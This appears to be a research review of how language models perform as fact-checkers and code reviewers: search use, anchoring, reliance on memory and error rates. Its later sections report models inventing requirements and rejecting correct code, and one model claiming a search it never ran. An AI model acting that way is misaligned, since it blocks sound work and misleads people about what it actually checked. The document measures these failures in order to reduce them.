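DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, compared how well models fact-check from memory, with web search and with curated evidence. They used about 6,100 claims that PolitiFact, a US fact-checking organisation, had rated on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The 15 models, all from early 2025 or earlier, could also answer that they had too little information. In the curated condition, each model received summaries of PolitiFact articles from a database of about 24,000.

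The score was macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and averages the results for the six ratings. Each rating's result combines how often the model is right when it gives that rating with the share of claims deserving that rating that it correctly identifies. The standard models scored about 0.1 to 0.3 from memory, and built-in reasoning helped little. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and GPT-4o mini's by 0.35. Google's Gemini models did worse in search mode than their standard versions and almost never cited a web page. With the curated summaries, the best models reached about 0.90.

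That last figure is less impressive than it looks, because a model could score well by finding the matching summary and copying its verdict. Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, which was also the reference label, and the summary for the right claim was among the top three results 96% of the time. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the main limit on these models is access to the right information, not their reasoning about it. To test that, they would have to remove the verdicts from the summaries and measure how much of the gain remained.

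The gain from web search has a similar weakness. When GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini searched the web without the summaries, 44% to 46% of their answers linked to PolitiFact's own article about the claim. A new claim has no such article yet. DeVerna and colleagues acknowledge that most of the claims they tested were older and that performance on breaking news may be worse.

They also found that the GPT models mostly cited websites with high reliability ratings and left-leaning audiences, even with PolitiFact excluded. They measured each site's political leaning by who shared it on Twitter. This measure doesn't show whether the verdicts leaned left, which would require comparing the two error rates on claims from each side.

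Open search didn't help in the legal test. Putta and colleagues asked GPT-4o to label 500 claims as supported, refuted or overruled (relying on a ruling the Court later overturned). It labeled 60.0% correctly from memory and 57.4% with web search, a difference of 13 claims that could easily be chance. Neither result is much better than answering "supported" every time, which would have scored 56%.

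Putta and colleagues blame the search results, which included loosely related cases and cases outside the list of 3,299 the model was allowed to cite. Citing a case outside the list lowers the score for evidence, but it doesn't by itself make a verdict wrong. Loosely related cases could have misled the model, though the experiment doesn't isolate their effect.

The results of the legal and political tests probably differed in part because PolitiFact had already published an answer to every political claim. A language model wrote the legal claims from case summaries, so probably no web page addressed them directly.

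### Snippets, full pages and events after training

Search is most needed for events after a model's training cutoff, the date its training data end. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, collected 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, such as footballers' transfers, deaths, company revenues and warnings on drug labels. They asked models about these facts in several ways, including whether a claim that gave either the old or the new value was accurate.

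Without search, the models judged between 46% and 58% of these claims correctly, not counting the times they declined to answer. Guessing would give about 50%. With search, they got between 77% and 98% right.

The remaining errors often began when a model searched but opened none of the pages it found. In one test on 8 August 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, checked the claim that Alex Chriss is the CEO of PayPal. Enrique Lores had replaced him on 1 March. Luna ran one search, which included Chriss's name and was limited to PayPal's website. It received 18 results, opened none and called the claim accurate, citing an outdated article on the site. A query that includes the name in the claim is likely to favour pages from when the claim was true.

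With OpenAI's own search tool, Luna answered from snippets alone, without opening a page, in 54% of its searches. To compare models fairly, Walters and colleagues also gave Luna and six open-weight configurations the same ten saved results for each fact. The share of searches answered from snippets alone then ranged from 3% for gpt-oss-120b to 76% for Qwen3 8B. Luna's share fell to 10%, so how often a model opens pages depends on the search tool as well as the model.

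Answers based only on search snippets were outdated 6.4% of the time (87 of 1,366), compared with 1.3% (8 of 632) when the model cited a page it had opened. The gap was largest for sports. Among the open-weight models, 20.2% of snippet-only answers about sports were outdated, compared with 2.1% when the model cited an opened page, although the 2.1% is based on only 48 answers. For 70% of the sports facts, at least one snippet named the player's old club, and for 72% at least one named the new club. A model that read only the snippets therefore often had to choose between two clubs.

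These figures don't prove that reading snippets causes the errors, because weaker models may both open fewer pages and make more mistakes, and some types of question may lead to both. Walters and colleagues therefore ran a more controlled test on 50 false claims, each giving an athlete's former club as the current one. The models judged the claims with no evidence, with the list of search results, or with the athlete's current Wikipedia page in the prompt.

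| Evidence | Gemma 4 31B | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 of 50 accepted | 5 of 30 | 1 of 50 |
| Search results, with the option to open pages | 14 of 50 | 11 of 47 | 16 of 49 |
| Correct page in the prompt | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 8 of 49 |

(The totals vary because some replies were empty.)

Putting the correct page in the prompt removed nearly all the errors of Gemma and gpt-oss-20b. Gemma had opened no page in any of its 14 failures with the search results. Qwen accepted only one outdated claim when given no evidence but 16 when it could search, so searching led to most of its errors. It still accepted eight with the correct page in the prompt, perhaps because an athlete's page usually mentions former clubs too and Qwen is a small model.

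The order of the text can also matter. After a searching model has read several long pages, the question is far back in its context. In another task, models had to find the one outdated line in a list of facts. Walters and colleagues reran 157 failed attempts with the question repeated after each page, and the models got 41 right. There was no comparison group that simply tried again, so some of those 41 might have succeeded without the repeated question.

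### When models trust search results too much

A reviewer anchors on its search results when it gives them more weight than they deserve. Qwen's errors with the sports claims are one example. A reviewer can also anchor when nobody knows the answer but the search returns something that looks like one.

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. The unanswerable ones were about the future ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), had a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or left out necessary information. The study used questions rather than claims, but a fact-checker faces a similar choice when no evidence could settle a claim.

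Search raised the nine models' average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but it lowered the share of unanswerable questions they correctly declined to answer, from about 54% to 48%. Most of that drop came from one small model, Hermes3 3B, whose rate fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The rates of the other eight fell by about 2.5 points on average.

The search results mattered much more. Xie and colleagues sorted the unanswerable questions by the kinds of documents the models found. When all the relevant documents seemed to offer an answer, the models correctly declined to give one only 16% to 20% of the time. When all of them indicated that there was none, the models declined 89% to 99% of the time. Some of this gap may reflect differences between the questions, because the researchers didn't choose which documents each search returned.

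They did control the documents in two other experiments. In the first, they added ten artificial documents per question to the search collection to signal when a question could not be answered. This raised the rate of correct refusals only from 50.2% to 53.8%, perhaps because the search tool seldom ranked the added documents highly. In the second, they replaced a 2025 copy of Wikipedia with one from 2018, which lowered correct refusals to 47.9% and barely changed accuracy on answerable questions.

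Telling models in the prompt that declining was a valid response to an unanswerable question worked better than the planted documents. Correct refusals rose to 60.2%, while accuracy on answerable questions fell by 1.5 points. So part of the problem was how readily the models answered, in addition to the quality of the evidence.

### When the verdict stays put

The opposite failure is a verdict that doesn't change when the evidence does. Bakke and Heggelund's experiment looks at first like an example. They report that about half the documents were unique to each instruction, based on Jaccard similarity, which is the number of documents two lists share divided by the number of distinct documents across both. The similarity ranged from 0.42 to 0.56. If the lists are equally long, between 28% and 41% of the documents in each list did not appear in the other, which is somewhat less than half but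 still a large change.

The verdict totals changed little. After the supporting passages, "supported" verdicts rose by 4 points and "refuted" verdicts fell by 4. After the refuting or balanced passages, no total changed by more than 0.8 points. But individual verdicts can change without affecting the totals, for example if 30 claims move from "supported" to "refuted" and 30 others move the other way. The hospice claim shows that individual verdicts did change.

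The model also seems unlikely to have produced stable totals by ignoring its evidence and relying on memory. When Bakke and Heggelund had Llama judge the claims from memory, it answered "not enough evidence" for 47% of them, compared with 2.4% in the ordinary system with search. The two sets of verdicts agreed on only 31% of the claims. A better explanation may be that the different documents contained much the same information, or that the decisive ones appeared in every list.

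Once the search had returned some documents, the system almost always gave a firm verdict instead of "not enough evidence", which is a concern in itself. Two-thirds of its verdicts were "refuted".

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, provide stronger evidence that models can keep a verdict after the evidence for it is removed. They gave models a claim and a set of sentences, and asked for a verdict and the sentences it was based on. They then deleted the cited sentences and asked again, repeating this four times. Once the supporting sentences were gone, the model should have switched to "not enough information".

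The table shows how much of its original accuracy each model kept after the deletions. A model that relied only on the evidence would keep none. The claims come from FEVER, a collection of claims about facts in Wikipedia, for example that Queen is a British rock band formed in London.

| Model | After the first deletion | After the fourth |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56% | 32% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 22% |
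| Qwen 2.5 32B | 33% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 25% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, standard fine-tuning | 89% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, also trained on examples without evidence | 1% | 0% |

The figures after the first deletion overstate the role of memory, because the remaining sentences may still support the claim. An article about Queen could easily mention London more than once. After four deletions, the remaining text is less likely to support the claim, so Llama and GPT-4o mini were more likely answering from memory or guessing.

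The subject of the claims matters too. GPT-4o mini kept 22% of its accuracy on the Wikipedia claims after four deletions, but only 1% to 3% on three collections of claims about science, climate and COVID-19. This fits the memory explanation, because well-known facts about bands and films appear many times in training data. Llama's results were less consistent, and it kept 27% of its accuracy on the climate claims.

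Standard fine-tuning, which trains a model further on examples of the task, made the problem much worse. But Deng and colleagues had excluded all claims labelled "not enough information", so every training example had a firm verdict and the evidence for it. The model may have learned that "not enough information" was never the right verdict, which is a different problem from relying on memory.

Their remedy is to train the model on each example twice, once with the evidence and once without it, and to make "not enough information" the correct answer when the evidence is missing. This almost eliminated the unsupported verdicts. With the full evidence, accuracy on the Wikipedia claims was about the same as after standard fine-tuning (95.7% compared with 96.2%), but accuracy on the climate claims was about 10 points lower. Some of that loss could be proper caution, if the model with standard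 fine-tuning had reached some of its correct verdicts from memory.

Walters and colleagues looked inside three models to see how old and new information compete. Their prompt stated that a player belonged to his old club and, in one version, added his current Wikipedia page. They estimated which answer the model was closest to giving at each layer of the network. Even when the models named the old club, the page had raised the new club's score, but it had lowered the old club's score far less than when they named the new one. Because the prompt itself named the old club, the conflict was partly between two pieces of text, so the experiment can't show how much of the error came from memory.

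Models seem most likely to anchor on search results when they have no firm memory to check them against, as with recent events and unanswerable questions. They are more likely to rely on memory when the fact is familiar and the evidence is missing. Clear contrary evidence can overcome a wrong memory. Gemma accepted half of the outdated sports claims when it had no evidence, but none when the prompt included the correct page.

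### Why silence is not refutation

Failing to find support for a claim does not show that it is false. Saeed and Razniewski (2026) account for this in *LLMpedia*. They had GPT-5 mini write roughly a million encyclopedia articles from memory. GPT-4.1 nano then took up to ten claims from each article it checked and compared them with the Wikipedia article on the same subject. It marked a claim "supported" if the evidence backed it, "refuted" if the evidence contradicted it, and "insufficient" if the evidence did neither.

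By this rule, 68.4% of the claims were supported, 1.2% were refuted and 30.5% had insufficient evidence. A system that treated every unsupported claim as false would have reported that almost 32% were false. Some of the claims with insufficient evidence are probably false, but the lack of evidence in Wikipedia doesn't show how many.

Even with a separate verdict for claims that the search results didn't address, the checking model seems to have called too many claims refuted. Saeed and Razniewski had a person check 99 of its verdicts, 33 of each kind. The person judged only 24 of the 99 claims to be refuted, so at least 9 of the model's 33 refutations were wrong. In a smaller sample checked against other websites, at least 3 of 10 refutations were wrong. Both samples were small and had a single human judge.

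Bayes' rule shows how far an empty search should lower belief in a claim. Let p be the probability that the claim is true before the search. Let t be the chance of finding no support if the claim is true, and f the chance of finding none if it is false. The probability after an empty search is

p × t / [p × t + (1 − p) × f]

Suppose that a claim starts with an 80% chance of being true and that the search finds no support for 98% of false claims. (For the other 2%, it turns up a page that repeats the error.) If the claim is about a vote in a village council, the search might find nothing 70% of the time even if the vote took place. The probability then falls only slightly:

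0.80 × 0.70 / (0.80 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.98) = 0.56 / 0.756 = 74%

If the claim is that an earthquake destroyed a capital city yesterday, a search would miss a true report perhaps 5% of the time. The same silence now counts heavily against the claim:

0.80 × 0.05 / (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.98) = 0.04 / 0.236 = 17%

With these starting figures, finding nothing about the claim makes it more likely to be false than true only if the search would miss fewer than about 24.5% of true claims.

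This miss rate varied widely in the snippet data from Walters and colleagues. The search results had no snippet reporting the death for 4 of 43 people who had died, and no snippet containing the new wording for 57 of 62 drug label changes. The table applies the same 80% and 98% to these miss rates.

| Situation | Chance of no support if the claim is true | Probability that it is true after an empty search |
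|---|---|---|
| Drug-label change, snippets only | 92% | 79% |
| Village council vote (assumed) | 70% | 74% |
| Death of a person with a Wikipedia page, snippets only | 9% | 28% |
| Destroyed capital city (assumed) | 5% | 17% |

A fact-checker that read only snippets would therefore learn almost nothing from failing to find a drug-label change. Repeating the search might not help, because a second query to the same search engine is likely to miss the same pages. Opening the label would help much more, since the new wording should be there if the claim is true.

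At 74%, "insufficient" is the right verdict. At 17%, a fact-checker can reasonably call the claim probably false, but it should explain that it found no reports where it would expect many. It shouldn't imply that a source contradicts the claim.

All of this assumes that the model searched. In Bakke and Heggelund's memory-only test, Llama had no search tool, but it still wrote about a supposed letter from Sean Connery to Steve Jobs: "After conducting a thorough search, I could not find any credible sources". That sentence is not evidence about the letter. The system's log of searches and opened pages is a better record of what the model looked for than the model's own account.

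### Checking the citations

A fact-checker's citations can be wrong even when its verdict is right, so some systems use another model to check the citations. This model receives a page and a statement and judges whether the page supports the statement. It doesn't have to search, but it still has to distinguish a page that contradicts the statement from one that doesn't address it.

Walters and colleagues call a citation unfaithful if the cited page contradicts the answer it is attached to. They found unfaithful citations in 6.4% of snippet-only answers, compared with 2.3% of answers that cited an opened page. Unfaithful citations were also a strong sign of a wrong verdict. When models failed to find the outdated line in a list of facts, 58% of their citations for that line were unfaithful, compared with 1.4% when they succeeded. A perfect citation checker would therefore have caught over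 half of the failures that had citations, with few false alarms.

Real checkers are less reliable. Putta and colleagues tried a small model trained for natural language inference, which means deciding whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They found its judgments on pairs of legal claims unusable because it missed how one ruling bears on another. They used a larger language model instead, which agreed with human annotators on 487 of 500 claims when it checked them against the case summaries. The annotators had already removed faulty claims from this set, so the result suggests that the larger model rarely flags sound claims, but doesn't show how many faulty ones it would miss.

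Walters and colleagues designed their citation checker so that it could not wrongly reject a citation. The model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reads the saved page without seeing the answer under review. It must support each finding with an exact quotation, and software then checks that the quotation is on the page. The checker can pass a citation, but when the case requires judgment, only a person can decide that the citation is unfaithful. Finding nothing relevant on the page never automatically counts as a contradiction.

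A person checked 194 of the model's passes blind and agreed with 181. Another 41 cases showed the opposite fault. In these, the model marked good citations about living people as unsupported, probably because biographies seldom state outright that their subject is still alive. The rule that sent such cases to a person kept this fault from affecting the reported rates, but it also made the process laborious, and the researchers graded 4,108 answers by hand.

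Even a perfect citation check would probably have passed Luna's answer about PayPal, because the cited article was out of date and described Chriss as the company's CEO. To catch that error, a checker would also have to compare the article's date with the date the claim refers to, and look for newer sources.

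## How looking for faults produces false alarms

A reviewer's instructions can tilt its verdict even when it has all the evidence it needs. The question "What is wrong with this program?" implies that something is wrong, and a model can comply only by naming a fault, whereas "Is this program correct?" allows either answer. Asking what is wrong can lower the reviewer's threshold for rejection by making it expect a fault and rewarding it for naming one.

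### Why a request for faults lowers the threshold

A sensible reviewer demands stronger evidence for a fault when it expects faults to be rare. Take a reviewer with a d′ of 2 that wants to make as few errors as possible. If it expects half the items to be flawed, its best threshold is the midpoint between the two curves, where it rejects 84% of flawed items and 16% of sound ones. If it expects only 5% to be flawed, its best threshold is higher:

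c = ln(0.95 / 0.05) / d′ = 2.94 / 2 = 1.47

Suppose that 5% of items are flawed, and that a reviewer acting on this rate rejects 32% of flawed items and 0.7% of sound ones. If a request for faults leads the reviewer to act as if half the items were flawed, it rejects 16% of sound items, although it separates sound from flawed work as well as before.

Language models probably don't do this calculation. But they may have learned something similar from text, because people rarely ask what is wrong with something they think is fine.

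The reward for naming a fault works through costs. Trębacz and colleagues want their code reviewer to make a comment only if its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost. Let p be the probability that the comment is right, B the benefit of a correct comment, V the cost of checking any comment, and A the damage done by a false alarm. The comment is worth making if

p × B − V − (1 − p) × A > 0, or p > (V + A) / (B + A)

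With B = 10, V = 1 and A = 4, the reviewer should report a fault when the probability that it is real is at least 36%. If a developer rewards the reviewer for real faults but doesn't penalize it for checking or false alarms, V and A are zero, so the threshold is too. The best policy is then to report every possible fault, however unlikely, and a language model can always come up with more.

### CriticGPT and the price of longer reviews

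OpenAI ran into this problem in 2024 with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticise code written by ChatGPT. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how contractors edited ChatGPT's code to insert subtle bugs. They wrote up each bug as if they had found it in a code review, and checked that an existing critic model missed it in at least one of three attempts.

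The contractors then rated several critiques of the altered code. A second model was trained to predict their ratings, and CriticGPT was trained by reinforcement learning to write critiques that this model scored highly. The contractors were told to favour critiques that were accurate, complete and concise and that avoided nitpicks, so the reward counted against invented bugs.

Even so, the training may have encouraged CriticGPT to find fault. Most of the programs it trained on contained an inserted bug, so it had few chances to learn when not to report a problem. The raters knew what the inserted bug was and could easily see whether a critique had caught it, but a false claim about an obscure software library would have been harder to spot. McAleese and colleagues did include some unaltered code, but raters agreed less about critiques of it, and training on it produced worse critics.

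CriticGPT caught more inserted bugs than experienced contractors did, although the contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. Longer critiques tended to catch more bugs, but they also contained more nitpicks and reported more bugs that didn't exist.

McAleese and colleagues therefore added a control for length. For each program, the software sampled 28 critiques, forcing the model to quote passages of code and comment on what was wrong with them. It then chose the critique with the highest value of

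predicted rating + m × number of quoted passages

Raising m favours critiques with more complaints, much as lowering a threshold does. The standard setting gave about four quoted passages per critique. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft often deleted comments and added them less often. They caught about as many bugs as the model alone and invented fewer.

### Changing only the instruction

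CriticGPT's control chooses among finished critiques, whereas OpenAI's later reviewer for Codex can be adjusted through the wording of its instructions. Trębacz and colleagues tested guidelines ranging from the strictest, which allowed only severe problems that the reviewer was certain about, to the loosest, which asked for "as many findings as possible". With looser guidelines, the reviewer found more real bugs but also made more spurious comments. Since the model stayed the same, this is good evidence that asking for more faults can by itself lower the threshold for reporting one. Access to the whole code repository, special software around the model and a newer model improved both measures at once, which a change of threshold can't do.

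Ho and colleagues' stricter prompt for research proposals also lowered the threshold, but it told models to presume low soundness, which tells them to reject more directly than a request to look for faults does. Few experiments isolate the effect of asking for faults and report both error rates, so the best evidence on false alarms comes from studies of neutral questions and of prompts that ask for explanations.

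### Rejection under a nearly neutral question

The 12 models that reviewed hardware code in *RTLReviewBench* made more than five times as many false rejections as false acceptances, although nobody had told them to find faults. Mahmud asked only whether each module was consistent with its specification, so the results mainly show how these models behave by default. The prompt may have pushed them slightly towards rejection, because it warned them not to assume that code with valid syntax works but did not warn them against assuming that unusual code is wrong.

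The modules are written in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. Of the 114 flawed modules, 97 are failed attempts by code-writing models and 17 contain faults that engineers inserted by hand. The flawed and correct modules have the same specifications, so differences in subject can't explain the gap between the two error rates. Mahmud removed six other pairs after an audit of the labels.

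Eleven of the 12 models missed at most 3.5% of the bugs. They differed far more in how often they rejected correct modules. Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 1.8% of the correct modules, while GPT-5.4 rejected 28.9%. Gemini 3.8 Flash caught every bug but rejected 13.2% of the correct modules.

Mahmud found three recurring causes in the models' explanations. Some models misapplied the rules of Verilog, such as those on how many bits a value occupies. Some invented requirements about timing, resets or coding style that the specification didn't contain. Others rejected legal constructs from SystemVerilog, a newer version of the language. The models that invented requirements treated conventions that are good practice in many circuits as conditions for passing the one under review, much as AI reviewers of scientific papers apply general standards in the wrong field.

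A reviewer that expects faults can also reject a flawed module for the wrong reason. Two models, with a third to break ties, compared the explanations for all 1,309 correct rejections with the actual bugs, and a person checked every explanation marked false. The reviewer had named the real defect in 94% of cases. Llama 3.3 70B did much worse, rejecting 74% of the flawed modules but correctly explaining the fault in only 41%. In one case, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected a module with a faulty reset, but they blamed a legal construct and never mentioned the reset. An engineer who followed their advice would have changed good code and left the bug in place.

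How rarely the models miss bugs also depends on the kind of bug. For 42 of the designs, Mahmud had a second flawed version, made by changing a single operator or value in the correct code. The models missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 artificial ones. Their false rejection rate was nearly the same in both tests, at 22% and 21%. A test built from simple artificial bugs would therefore make these reviewers look better at catching flaws, but would show about the same rate of false alarms.

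### When the prompt also asks for an explanation and a fix

AI reviewers can reject more correct work when they are asked for more than a verdict. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models more than 700 short programming tasks, each with a correct solution and a buggy one. The simplest prompt asked only for a yes-or-no verdict on whether the code met the requirement. A second prompt also asked for a brief explanation of either verdict. The fullest prompt asked for a verdict and, if the answer was no, an explanation and corrected code.

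The table gives the results on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems. Each cell shows the false rejection rate, then the false acceptance rate.

| Model | Verdict only | Verdict, then explanation | Verdict, then explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% / 2.4% | 58.5% / 0% | 73.2% / 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% / 2.4% | 34.1% / 1.2% | 36.0% / 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% / 8.5% | 23.2% / 7.3% | 34.1% / 5.5% |
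| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% / 6.7% | 31.1% / 14.6% | 48.8% / 4.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% / 17.1% | 86.6% / 6.7% | 84.1% / 6.1% |

With the fullest prompt, all five models rejected correct code more often and accepted buggy code less often than with the simplest one. GPT-4o made 4 fewer false acceptances but 77 more false rejections.

In the models where both measures can be calculated, this looks mostly like a change of threshold. Neither Mistral nor Llama got better at telling good code from bad between the first prompt and the last. Mistral's d′, which measures that ability, fell from about 1.9 to 1.7, and Llama's fell from about 0.8 to 0.5. The threshold, c, moved from −0.6 to −0.8 for Mistral and from −0.6 to −1.3 for Llama.

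Some of the smaller differences may be noise. Jin and Chen report a second set of results for the fullest prompt, as the baseline for a filter that runs the proposed fixes. In that set, Gemini rejected 25.0% of the correct HumanEval solutions, compared with 34.1% in the first set, and so no more than under the simplest prompt. Claude rejected 46.0% instead of 36.0%. GPT-4o's figure hardly changed, at 70.7%, so its large increase is much less likely to be noise.

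The effect of the middle prompt is also hard to explain as a response to a request for faults, because the prompt asked for reasons whether the code was right or wrong. It still more than doubled GPT-4o's false rejections. Perhaps a request for an explanation suggests a stricter kind of review. But under the same prompt, Mistral rejected correct code less often and accepted buggy code more than twice as often.

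Jin and Chen sorted the reasons that models gave for 4,190 rejections of correct code. In almost half (48.2%), the model claimed a logical error, often without giving an input on which the code would fail. In another 14.1% it added a requirement, in 13.2% it claimed a mistake at a boundary (such as "less than" where the code needed "less than or equal to"), and in 11.7% it misread the requirement. Complaints about style or speed were rare. Most of the rejections reported functional bugs that didn't exist, and a programmer can't dismiss such a report without checking the code.

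### Whether the reasons come before the verdict

Mahmud's results seem to contradict Jin and Chen's. Asking for step-by-step reasoning improved several of Mahmud's reviewers, while asking for explanations made most of Jin and Chen's reviewers reject more correct code. The order of the answer may explain much of the difference. Jin and Chen always asked for the verdict first, so the model gave it before writing any analysis. Asking for an explanation and a fix could still influence the verdict, because the model reads the whole prompt before it answers.

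Mahmud tested three models with prompts that asked for either the verdict or the reason first. Some prompts of each kind also told the model to trace the logic step by step.

| Model | Order | Step-by-step tracing | False rejection | False acceptance | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Verdict first | No | 58.8% | 1.8% | 1.9 | −1.2 |
| | Verdict first | Yes | 61.4% | 3.5% | 1.5 | −1.1 |
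| | Reason first | No | 33.3% | 10.5% | 1.7 | −0.4 |
| | Reason first | Yes | 19.3% | 8.8% | 2.2 | −0.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Verdict first | No | 53.5% | 2.6% | 1.9 | −1.0 |
| | Verdict first | Yes | 58.8% | 3.5% | 1.6 | −1.0 |
| | Reason first | No | 23.7% | 13.2% | 1.8 | −0.2 |
| | Reason first | Yes | 18.4% | 14.0% | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Verdict first | No | 38.6% | 3.5% | 2.1 | −0.8 |
| | Verdict first | Yes | 34.2% | 1.8% | 2.5 | −0.9 |
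| | Reason first | No | 27.2% | 2.6% | 2.5 | −0.7 |
| | Reason first | Yes | 15.8% | 3.5% | 2.8 | −0.4 |

(The last two columns follow from the error rates and are rough, because they depend on a few missed bugs.)

When the models gave their verdict before their reason, telling them to trace the logic made their answers about three times as long but did not improve accuracy on average. All three models rejected far fewer correct modules when they gave the reason first.

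Along with this improvement, putting the reason first raised the false acceptance rates of the two GPT-4.1 models from 1.8% and 2.6% to more than 10%. Their d′ barely changed or fell slightly, so the new order mainly moved their thresholds towards the midpoint. Adding step-by-step tracing to the new order raised d′ somewhat. Gemma, by contrast, made far fewer false rejections without missing more bugs.

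The same prompt change did little to help most of the other nine models, several of which already reasoned at length before answering. Llama 3.3 70B's false rejections fell from 41.2% to 28.9%, but its false acceptances rose from 26.3% to 36.0%, and its accuracy rose by less than one percentage point.

A comparison across all 12 models fits the same explanation. The five that typically answered in fewer than 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) rejected 29% to 59% of correct modules under the standard prompt. The other seven, which wrote or reasoned more, rejected 2% to 16%. But the models differ in many other ways, so the length of their reasoning may not explain the difference.

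In Jin and Chen's study, GPT-4o's verdicts sometimes contradicted its explanations. In 93% of these contradictions, it rejected the code and then gave an explanation that supported it. If it had written the explanation first, it might have accepted those programs. Gemini did the opposite in 88% of its contradictions, accepting code and then describing a fault in it. Reasoning first could therefore correct wrong rejections or wrong acceptances, depending on the model.

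In *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025), Jin and Chen had already tried prompts that put the analysis before the verdict. One had the model list the obligations in the requirement, check the code against each and then decide. Another had it describe what the program should do and what the code does, then compare the two. GPT-4o accepted 52.4% of the correct HumanEval solutions when asked only for a verdict, 72.0% with the list and 85.4% with the comparison.

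But the list of obligations lowered GPT-4o's acceptance from 63.7% to 48.3% on MBPP, another set of Python problems. The 2025 experiment also used only correct code, so a model that accepted everything would have scored 100%. The new prompts may have helped the models understand the code or just made them more lenient.

The order of verdict and explanation probably doesn't account for all the false rejections. In the standard prompt, Mahmud already asked for a short reason after the verdict, so that prompt is closer to Jin and Chen's middle prompt than to their simplest one. Mahmud's results therefore can't show how much asking for any explanation at all adds to false rejection, and Mahmud didn't ask for a fix. A direct test would use Jin and Chen's fullest prompt on both correct and buggy code, once with the verdict first and once with it last.

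### When reviewers accept too much

Other judges are just as biased in the opposite direction. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) studied feedback on 366 faulty Python programs written by high-school students. Fourteen models wrote feedback on the programs, and then all 14 judged whether each piece was valid. Experts labelled the feedback from six of the models. Labelling the feedback from the five models added to an earlier dataset took about 200 hours.

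Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues call this "agreeableness bias". About a quarter of the invalid feedback was accepted by all 14 judges.

A judge at those two limits would have a d′ of about 1.1 and a c of about +1.2, a lean towards acceptance as large as GPT-4.1's lean towards rejection in Mahmud's test. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback (53.5%) but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback. Its d′ is also about 1.1 and its c is about +0.4, so it was stricter than that judge but no better at telling good feedback from bad.

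The two studies may have found opposite results partly because "accept" means something different in each task. In Mahmud's test, a model that finds too many faults rejects correct code. In Jain and colleagues' test, every program was faulty and the item under review was usually a claim about what was wrong with it, so a model that finds too many faults would readily accept the claim. The same bias toward finding faults could therefore produce false rejections in Mahmud's test and false acceptances in Jain and colleagues' test.

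This can't explain all the errors. About a fifth of the invalid feedback referred to parts of the program that didn't exist, which a careful judge should have caught no matter how many faults it expected.

The prompt also gave the judges reasons to be lenient. It attributed the feedback to a teaching assistant, whom a model might presume competent, although it added that the feedback might be invalid. The worked example showed a judge approving feedback, and examples with favourable verdicts can raise acceptance. The judges also had to write their analysis before giving each verdict, an order that reduced rejections in Mahmud's test.

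The standard was broad enough that feedback counted as valid even if it just suggested a stylistic improvement or explained code that needed no explanation. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge would seldom be wrong to say "valid". The judges didn't know that figure, but they could have inferred from the task that most feedback would pass.

Jain and colleagues didn't vary these features one at a time, so the effect of each is unknown. A useful experiment would ask the same judge two questions about the same program: "Is this code correct?" and "Is this comment about a bug correct?" If the judge wrongly answered no to the first and yes to the second, a general tendency to judge code faulty would explain both errors.

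### Why most alarms are false when flaws are rare

False rejections do the most damage when nearly all the work is sound. Half of the modules in Mahmud's test were flawed. Suppose instead that an engineer gives 1,000 modules to GPT-5.4, and 50 of them are flawed. At its measured rates, GPT-5.4 catches 96.5% of the flawed modules, or about 48, and rejects 28.9% of the 950 correct ones, or about 275. The engineer receives about 323 alarms, and only 15% of them are for flawed modules.

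Claude Haiku 5.5 has the same false acceptance rate, so it also catches about 48 flawed modules. But it rejects only 1.8% of the correct modules, or about 17. The engineer receives about 65 alarms, and 74% of them are right. The table shows the same calculation for other numbers of flawed modules.

| Flawed modules in 1,000 | GPT-5.4: alarms | GPT-5.4: share right | Claude Haiku 5.5: alarms | Claude Haiku 5.5: share right |
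|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 627 | 77% | 492 | 98% |
| 50 | 323 | 15% | 65 | 74% |
| 10 | 296 | 3% | 27 | 35% |

Catching more flawed modules would hardly help GPT-5.4 here, because even if it caught all 50, only two more of its alarms would be right. When 50 of 1,000 modules are flawed, a reviewer that catches 96.5% of the flawed ones must wrongly reject fewer than about 5% of the sound modules for most of its alarms to be right. When only 10 are flawed, it must wrongly reject fewer than about 1%.

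These figures assume that the error rates stay the same outside the test. The modules were short, at 6 to 134 lines, and some of the correct ones may have been in the models' training data. Haiku's rate is also uncertain because it is based on only 2 false rejections out of 114. The true rate could plausibly be from 0.2% to 6%. In the example with 50 flawed modules, 96% of Haiku's alarms would be right at the lower rate and about 45% at the higher one.

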